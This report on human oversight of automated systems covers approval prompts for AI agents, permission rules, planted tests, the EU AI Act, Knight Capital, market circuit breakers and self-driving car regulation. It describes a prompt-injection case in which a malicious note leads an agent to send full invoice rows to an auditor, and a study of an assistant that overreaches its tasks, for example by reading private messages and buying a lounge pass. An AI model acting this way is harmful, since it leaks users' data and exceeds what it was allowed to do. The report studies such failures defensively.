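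Some of the evidence Green cites is more favourable to human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors of a screening algorithm. Green also cites experiments which found that people use a machine's advice better if they have to record their own judgement before seeing it. Green considers it an open question how good oversight can become, but doubts that training or design could remove the problem entirely.

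Overseeing an agent should be easier than overseeing a prediction, because a competent developer can see that a command will erase a live database, whereas nobody can tell whether a risk score is right by looking at the defendant. Yet testers approved 86% of the swapped commands, which were clearly dangerous. If they could recognise the danger, they weren't paying enough attention, and a company can do more about inattention than about an impossible task.

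Green's second step has less evidence behind it than the first. The Wisconsin and Detroit cases show how a promise of oversight can excuse a poor system, but Green does not measure how often agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. The proposed remedy is still good. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the case. Public approval would make little sense for a furniture maker's invoice agent, but requiring evidence would still be reasonable, because the company could test whether its clerk catches forged invoices before relying on the clerk.

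### Showing what an action would bring about

A reviewer may also miss a dangerous action because the approval request leaves out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

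Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. In the example, the statement is that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then judges whether the instruction allows that. A separate program writes the statement from its own record of which files the agent read and wrote, rather than from the agent's account of its work.

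Eighty unpaid volunteers tested the screen, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
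| The details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 percentage points, but this further reduction is uncertain: after adjustment, the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with the new screen, the same number as with the log.

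Even with the least detailed prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. However, they were judging different requests and had nothing else to do. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas a developer might see one dangerous request in a month. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main risk when violations are that rare, but their study could not test this. The screen would also take more of the developer's time. Volunteers needed twice as long with it as with a short description and found the work much more demanding.

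The program behind the screen may be more useful for blocking actions directly than for informing reviewers. In a separate test without people, it detected 107 of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. A record that is reliable enough to inform a reviewer is often reliable enough for the program to stop a clear violation without one. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving people the cases in which the record is incomplete, and telling them what is missing.

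### Letting users write the rules

If people judge badly when interrupted, they might judge better in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and included reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

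One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask about | Own rules |
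|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved, when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

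Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they had to decide during the day whether to allow the actions those rules covered, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action without stopping any necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

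Yan cannot say why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so how safe users feel is a poor way to judge a permission system.

Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, but a traveller may be glad that the assistant rang the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 people with their own rules who received that request approved it. But 17 of 23 let the assistant read private messages, which is harder to explain this way. The design is also flawed, because Yan recruited extra participants for the third group alone after random assignment had ended. The original random sample gave a similar result, but it had only 16 people in that group.

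A rule set in advance protects people only if it decides whether an action is allowed without asking them again. Yan suggests showing users which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague while requiring approval for new recipients.

### Plans, fewer requests, second approvers and planted tests

The 39% rejection rate is a reason to have people approve plans. A plan shows the reviewer what the agent is trying to do, and it arrives at a natural pause. But the agent can depart from the plan after reading a malicious email or, as at PocketOS, finding a forgotten token. Approval therefore protects a company only if something outside the model holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does by running it as a fixed program. Anthropic did not plant a dangerous step in a plan, so its data don't show whether people would notice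 one. For long tasks, a company might ask for approval at each stage, since by the end an early mistake may already have spoiled the later work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single check at the end.

Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. If that rate holds elsewhere, a company that cut requests to a handful a day would still miss about five dangerous commands in six. Yan's participants who had their own rules received far fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, yet they were more willing to approve the overreaching ones. Cutting the number of requests helps most if the company uses the time it saves to give reviewers the information that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had.

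If two approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and made mistakes independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. In the folder example, they would prevent an average loss of $2.54 but cost more than $4, so asking would still not be worthwhile. Real pairs would probably do worse. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and each approver may check less carefully because the other is also checking. Two approvers make more sense for rare, very large risks, with each working from separate information. The furniture maker could have one person compare a large invoice with the delivery record while another phones the supplier to confirm the account number.

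Planted tests are the most promising of these ideas, because they would at least let a company measure how often its approvers catch dangerous actions. They could follow the model of Anthropic's experiment. From time to time, the system would replace the text of a real request with something dangerous and record the answer, and nothing would run if the approver said yes. About 50 tests would distinguish a team that catches 14% of dangerous requests from one that catches half, since chance would shift the lower figure by only about 10 percentage points. The company could then use its measured catch rate in the rule instead of a guess.

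Tests might also keep reviewers alert by making dangerous requests more common. This is plausible but unproven. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw many unsafe requests and did better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that frequency was the reason. Planted requests must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests and approve everything else.

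### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Most coding agents would fall outside this category. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

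Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it does not require them to approve every action. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

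Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They support the law's attention to psychology but find the duty weak. Awareness is a modest goal if instructions do not prevent the bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded. A provider might also argue that a warning in the manual was enough to meet the duty.

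The duty also falls only on the provider, arguably the wrong party. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where managers decide how many cases each person reviews and how quickly. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers but doesn't mention automation bias. The duty is hard to enforce too, because to prove that an official deferred too much to a machine, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows.

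Laux and Ruschemeier would keep human oversight, though Green's work might tempt some readers to abandon it. They propose that the technical standards being prepared under the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The standards could go further and require planted test cases, which avoid the problem of proof because whoever plants a case knows the right answer.

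The standards bodies have more time than the EU originally planned. The Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

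## What can replace approval when a decision is too fast for a person?

Human approval can also fail because the answer comes too late. Some automated systems act within thousandths of a second, and others act slowly but so often that no team could answer all their requests. People then have to decide in advance or check the results afterwards, and the system needs some way to stay safe in between.

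### Is there time to ask?

An approval takes time in five stages. A person or program detects that a decision is needed and informs the approver. The approver works out what is happening and decides, and then the system acts on the decision. Approval can prevent harm only if

detect + inform + understand + decide + act < time until harm

The deadline for a person's answer is the last moment when it could still prevent or limit harm, which may be well before anyone notices any damage.

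Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them, infects a computer at the furniture maker and will reach the shared customer files in ten minutes. Security software detects it after 30 seconds, and the alert reaches the IT manager a minute later. She needs eight minutes to understand it and one minute to decide, and disconnecting the computer takes ten seconds. The total is 10 minutes and 40 seconds, so the files are lost. Even with instant detection, she would be ten seconds too late. If she spent two minutes on the alert instead of eight, she would respond in time, but she might simply be agreeing to whatever the software proposed.

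These response times also vary. A manager who usually answers within five minutes will sometimes be asleep, so a company should test slow responses as well as average ones.

### Are there enough reviewers?

Even a decision that can wait for a person may wait too long if many others are ahead of it. If λ requests arrive each hour and each takes s hours to review, the company needs more than λ × s reviewers, or the backlog will keep growing.

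Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls an hour and, as in Anthropic's data, about one in 125 is irreversible. If the company requires approval for those, its reviewers will receive 80 requests an hour. At two minutes each, two reviewers can answer only 60, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After eight hours, 160 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes before anyone reviews it.

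Even with just enough reviewers, approvals can come late because requests tend to arrive in bursts. Suppose one reviewer can answer 30 requests an hour. In the standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average time from arrival to answer is four minutes when 15 requests arrive an hour and 20 minutes when 27 do. This delay counts towards the time test, so an approval that works on a quiet morning may come too late on a busy afternoon. An attacker could also fill the queue on purpose.

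Reviewers can clear a backlog by spending one minute on each request instead of two. The faster pace may mean that they have stopped reading the requests, though a manager might welcome it as efficiency.

### Limits and simple monitors

Pre-set limits, such as the furniture maker's €5,000 rule, let people decide while they still have time to think. But someone has to foresee what needs limiting and choose a sensible number. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recently found that some firms had set unreasonable limits on the capital and credit their trades could use. A limit far above normal activity won't prevent much harm, even though it will rarely interrupt anyone.

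A fixed limit also works poorly for a machine whose safe range changes from moment to moment. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles this with two controllers. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. The backup is a simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly. A monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety, and hands over control before that stops being true.

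Suppose an AI model controls how fast a chemical tank fills. The level can rise by up to 2 centimetres a second, and the valve takes five seconds to close. A monitor therefore has to start closing the valve while at least 10 centimetres of space remain. This rule doesn't depend on why the model kept filling the tank, so the engineers can replace the model without having to prove that the new one is safe.

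This works only if the engineers have the physics right and the monitor has its own sensor. If the model and the monitor rely on the same faulty gauge, neither will detect the danger. Engineers also have to be able to define a safe state. That is fairly easy for a tank, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether an email will ruin a business relationship.

### When nobody answers

A system that asks for approval needs a safe fallback in case no one answers. The furniture maker's payment system holds a €12,000 payment until a clerk responds, and a short delay rarely does much harm.

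Because an aircraft can't stop in flight, Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, has to fly it somewhere safe if the pilot can't. According to Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, someone presses a guarded button, and the system contacts air traffic control, flies to a suitable runway, lands and shuts down. It has limited ability to deal with other traffic, closed runways and new routes from controllers. These limits are acceptable in an emergency because otherwise nobody would be flying the aircraft, but they would make the system a poor choice for routine flights.

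A fallback can also cause harm. A self-driving car that stops to wait for remote assistance may block an ambulance. If false alarms can shut down a factory, an attacker may find it easier to trigger the shutdown than to break into the machines.

### Buying time

Some systems can delay an action to give a person time to review it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which it extended after the PocketOS accident, gives customers time to notice a mistake. The delay helps only if somebody checks within those 48 hours, and it also makes customers wait when they need their data deleted.

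In other cases, if an action is easy to reverse, the system can act at once and let a person review it afterwards. The furniture maker's security software could disconnect the infected computer after 30 seconds and then alert the IT manager. If it was a false alarm, she reconnects the computer and an employee has lost a few minutes' work. Banks do much the same when they block a suspicious card payment. An AI agent could handle more complicated attacks by comparing alerts from many computers and choosing which computers to isolate before a person has read the first alert.

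A company might instead require approval before an agent disconnects a computer, as in the CaMeLoT example. Either rule can be right, depending on the computer. Disconnecting an office laptop does little harm, but disconnecting the server that controls a production line might cost more than the attack. A company could list the computers that need approval and let the agent isolate the rest.

An agent that isolates infected computers has to read log entries and emails that attackers can influence, so a prompt injection might cause it to isolate healthy computers. The company could let it isolate up to five computers in ten minutes without approval. That rule would limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, but in a real outbreak the sixth infected computer would have to wait for a person.

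Rate limits put a ceiling on how much harm a system can do before someone stops it:

maximum loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it

If a company can bear a loss of $100,000 and its staff need 20 minutes to respond, the system should not be able to lose more than $5,000 a minute. Without a rate limit, a stop switch can't guarantee that the loss stays within $100,000. Staff also need to know when to use the switch, because they may hesitate to stop a profitable system on suspicion alone.

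### When the machine overrules the pilot

Fast decisions sometimes require a machine to overrule a person, the reverse of human approval. In the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last instant so that the pilot stays in control for as long as possible. That leaves no time to ask permission, and the pilot may be unconscious. In one case, a student blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system levelled the aircraft and began to climb, and the student came round and pulled up harder. *Auto-GCAS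 Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports a rescue of this kind that observers considered the system's fourth confirmed save.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are several years old, so the total is probably higher now. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. Both organisations helped build the system, and their counts don't show how often it took over unnecessarily or how often a pilot crashed despite it.

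Still, the case for letting Auto GCAS overrule a person is unusually strong. No pilot wants to hit the ground by accident, the manoeuvre lasts only seconds, and the pilot can override it. Few other systems meet all these conditions. A defensive weapon may have as little time to act, but it can kill someone who was not attacking. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, so an error in either could make it pull up needlessly or too late.

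### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its share-trading software kept sending orders that no customer wanted. The company relied on people to stop the software, which worked much faster than they did.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the accident. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the error developed over nine years. Knight's SMARS program split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its Power Peg function counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counting to another part of the program without checking whether Power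 Peg still worked.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code to take part in a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight of its SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no procedure that required it.

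From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted what it had traded.

The faulty code received 212 customer orders. In response, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

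Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an internal account known as the 33 Account. But their monitoring tool gave no alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to see where these trades came from.

Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This rollback, a common fallback when new software fails, activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

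### Which check would have stopped it?

Knight had already set a suitable limit of $2 million on the 33 Account's holdings, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

The account built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, a working $2 million limit would have taken effect in less than a second. Trading may have been slower at first, before staff spread the fault to the other servers, but even at a tenth of the average rate the limit would have taken effect after about eight seconds. If the loss had been in proportion to the position, it would have been about $140,000.

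| When | Check that Knight lacked | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 August | A second technician reviews the installation | Knight finds the server it missed |
| From 8:01 | Staff treat the error emails as alerts | Staff have up to 89 minutes to fix the fault before trading opens |
| 9:30, at the first surplus order | Software compares outgoing orders with customers' orders | Knight sends nothing its customers did not ask for |
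| Seconds later | Software enforces the $2 million limit | Knight loses perhaps $140,000 |
| 9:35 | A rule tells staff to disconnect SMARS | Knight loses perhaps $50 million |

If the loss grew steadily, as assumed in the last row, even well-prepared people who took only five minutes to act would probably have been far too slow. People could have prevented the accident in the days before it, and perhaps in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

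The SEC already required automatic checks of this kind. It had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to do several things before an order reaches the market:

- reject an order that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit;
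- reject an order with an unreasonable price or size, or one that appears to be a duplicate;
- block trading in securities that the firm or customer may not trade;
- allow only approved people and accounts to use the trading system.

Staff responsible for surveillance must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. At Knight, people were doing what the automatic limits were meant to do. The SEC also found that Knight's position limits for some trading groups did not count orders already sent but not yet filled. A fast program can send far more orders than its account can cover before the first trades appear there, so a limit has to count both unfilled orders and completed trades.

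Knight did have a price check that stopped orders more than 9.5% away from the best price on the market. The check didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening, and it would have allowed any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices.

An earlier accident could have prompted a wider review in October 2011, when Knight used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other programs could also send mistaken orders. It had a strong reason to set good limits because its own money was at risk, so self-interest is evidently not always enough to ensure that a firm sets them.

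### Halting a whole market

A broker's limits apply only to that broker. When many traders sell at once, each may be within its own limits while prices collapse, so exchanges also deliberately delay trading. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. Part of the fall took place in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where it trades, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price rose by more than 40 points.

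CME Group (2010) says the five-second pause let traders enter and change orders, which led to the recovery. It was praising its own system, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that regulators also found that selling pressure eased and prices stabilised after the pause. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to understand a falling market, so the pause probably helped largely by giving other traders' programs time to respond. It did not stop the fund manager's selling program, which had contributed to the fall and kept selling for about six more minutes while the price rose.

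Market-wide trading halts in the US last long enough for people to think. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had begun trading.

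The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the four halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms, so its members were judging rules that they ran or worked under. On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. Prices may have fallen for good reasons and might have fallen further without the halts, so these losses don't prove that the halts failed.

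*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* concluded that trading halts helped overall. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume rose and more buyers came forward for the shares that had fallen most.

Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the 2020 halts. This is evidence against the effect on those four days, but traders might behave differently in a slower decline.

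South Korea has halted share trading several times in 2026. On 28 July, its main share index, the KOSPI, stayed more than 8% down for over a minute, which triggered a 20-minute halt. A ten-minute auction at a single price follows such a halt (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The exchange halted trading again the next day after another fall of more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes another 20-minute halt on 15 October. A halt gives people time to reconsider, but many may still want to sell when it ends.

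A delay also achieves little if nobody uses it. During the day, trading in a US share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Some US exchanges plan to trade for 23 hours a day, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets different rules for the night, due to start on 6 December 2026. Shares generally may not trade at night more than 20% above or below recent reference prices. If a share reaches that limit, trading will not pause automatically, but an exchange can halt it for the rest of the night. This makes sense because a five-minute pause at three in the morning might attract few buyers, whereas many more people will be trading the next day.

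### Who is responsible for harm within the limits?

One objection to pre-set limits is that people who approve a limit have not approved any particular action under it. The manager who set the €5,000 limit never saw the duplicate €900 invoice and would have refused to pay it, so calling that payment "human-approved" would be misleading.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that limits are a weaker form of control. When the manager set the limit, she could look up past payments, estimate the worst loss and take a week to decide. The testers who approved 86% of Anthropic's dangerous commands could see each command and still missed the danger. Deciding beforehand can still be a form of control, as McDermid argued, if the people who set the limits have considered what could go wrong within them and would accept it.

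Some decisions fail that condition however carefully people set the limits. An employer, for example, can't accept a certain number of unfair rejections in advance. When the facts of a single case matter this much, the company should allow enough time for a person to consider them, even if a machine could answer at once.

When harm occurs within the limits, the organisation that set them should answer for it. It chose how much risk to take, it benefits from the speed, and it can change the limits. The person watching the screen usually had no say in them. If the software ignored a limit, whoever was responsible for enforcing it may share the blame, but the organisation should still compensate outsiders and settle with its supplier afterwards.

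The Market Access Rule similarly requires a broker to keep its financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control. The broker may let a customer that is also a broker run some of the other checks, but it remains responsible for them. After the accident, the SEC brought its first enforcement action under the rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC faulted Knight for missing controls and inadequate reviews, and did not treat the technician's slip as the whole explanation.

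The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a statement in March 2012, five months before the accident. Because of a drafting error, it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, and neither the chief executive nor the eight senior employees who signed similar statements noticed. People can approve limits as carelessly as they approve individual actions. A company can guard against this by testing the limit, for example by checking that a $2 million limit blocks a $3 million practice order in a copy of the system.

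## Who decides when a car drives itself?

People control self-driving cars mainly through decisions they make beforehand. Regulators decide where and when a car may drive itself, and its maker decides how it will respond to danger. Some systems also depend on a person during the journey, who may be an operator in the driver's seat, a driver who must take over on request, or an agent in a distant office.

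### Permission to drive

A regulator approves a self-driving system for particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In California, a company needs permission from two agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers.

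California's DMV and CPUC have both widened their approval of Waymo. The DMV enlarged the company's permitted area on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Until then, Waymo's cars in Northern California had to stay on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose. The CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's matching request on 14 August 2026.

California's DMV announced stricter rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Automotive Fleet reports that each stage of testing must cover 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

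The 50,000-mile requirement for cars is low. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about two hours. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a test of 50,000 miles can reveal common faults but almost nothing about fatal crashes. Regulators therefore have to rely on the safety case and on what they learn after approval.

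If problems appear later, the DMV can narrow its approval without withdrawing it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says the new rules let the agency limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

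### Waymo's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and on 6 November another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

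Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. In the spring it suspended freeway driving and then recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed construction zones (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). It later resumed freeway driving. After the November order, it stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere in the US, although the DMV has no power outside California.

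Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Even if that figure is right, the ban was reasonable. Construction zones make up a small part of the miles in Waymo's average, so the cars could be very safe overall and still endanger road workers. A regulator that approves cars by operating condition can deal with that danger while the cars continue to serve ordinary streets. But the DMV can respond only to problems it knows about, and road workers faced the same danger in November as in May.

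The DMV can also suspend a permit completely, as it did with Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

### Britain and the United Nations

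Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also ties approval to particular places and circumstances. Its general standard is that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes a company responsible for how each approved vehicle drives. If a car can hand control back to someone inside, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when prompted. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

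The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that many countries apply when they approve new models. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The first version, adopted in 2020, limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes. The forum planned to adopt broader rules in June 2026 that would also cover fully driverless vehicles.

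### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

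| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", and does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
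| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The hold ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It detected her early enough, but kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

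Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried about false alarms. A car that braked hard for a danger that didn't exist could injure its occupants or cause the car behind to hit it. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say that sudden braking was the reason. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when the hold began.

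The alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, so it failed the time test. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to disengage. For a similar response to begin in time, the alarm would have had to sound about three seconds before impact, when the software did not place the woman in the car's path.

Uber relied on the operator to notice danger without an alarm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again six seconds before the crash.

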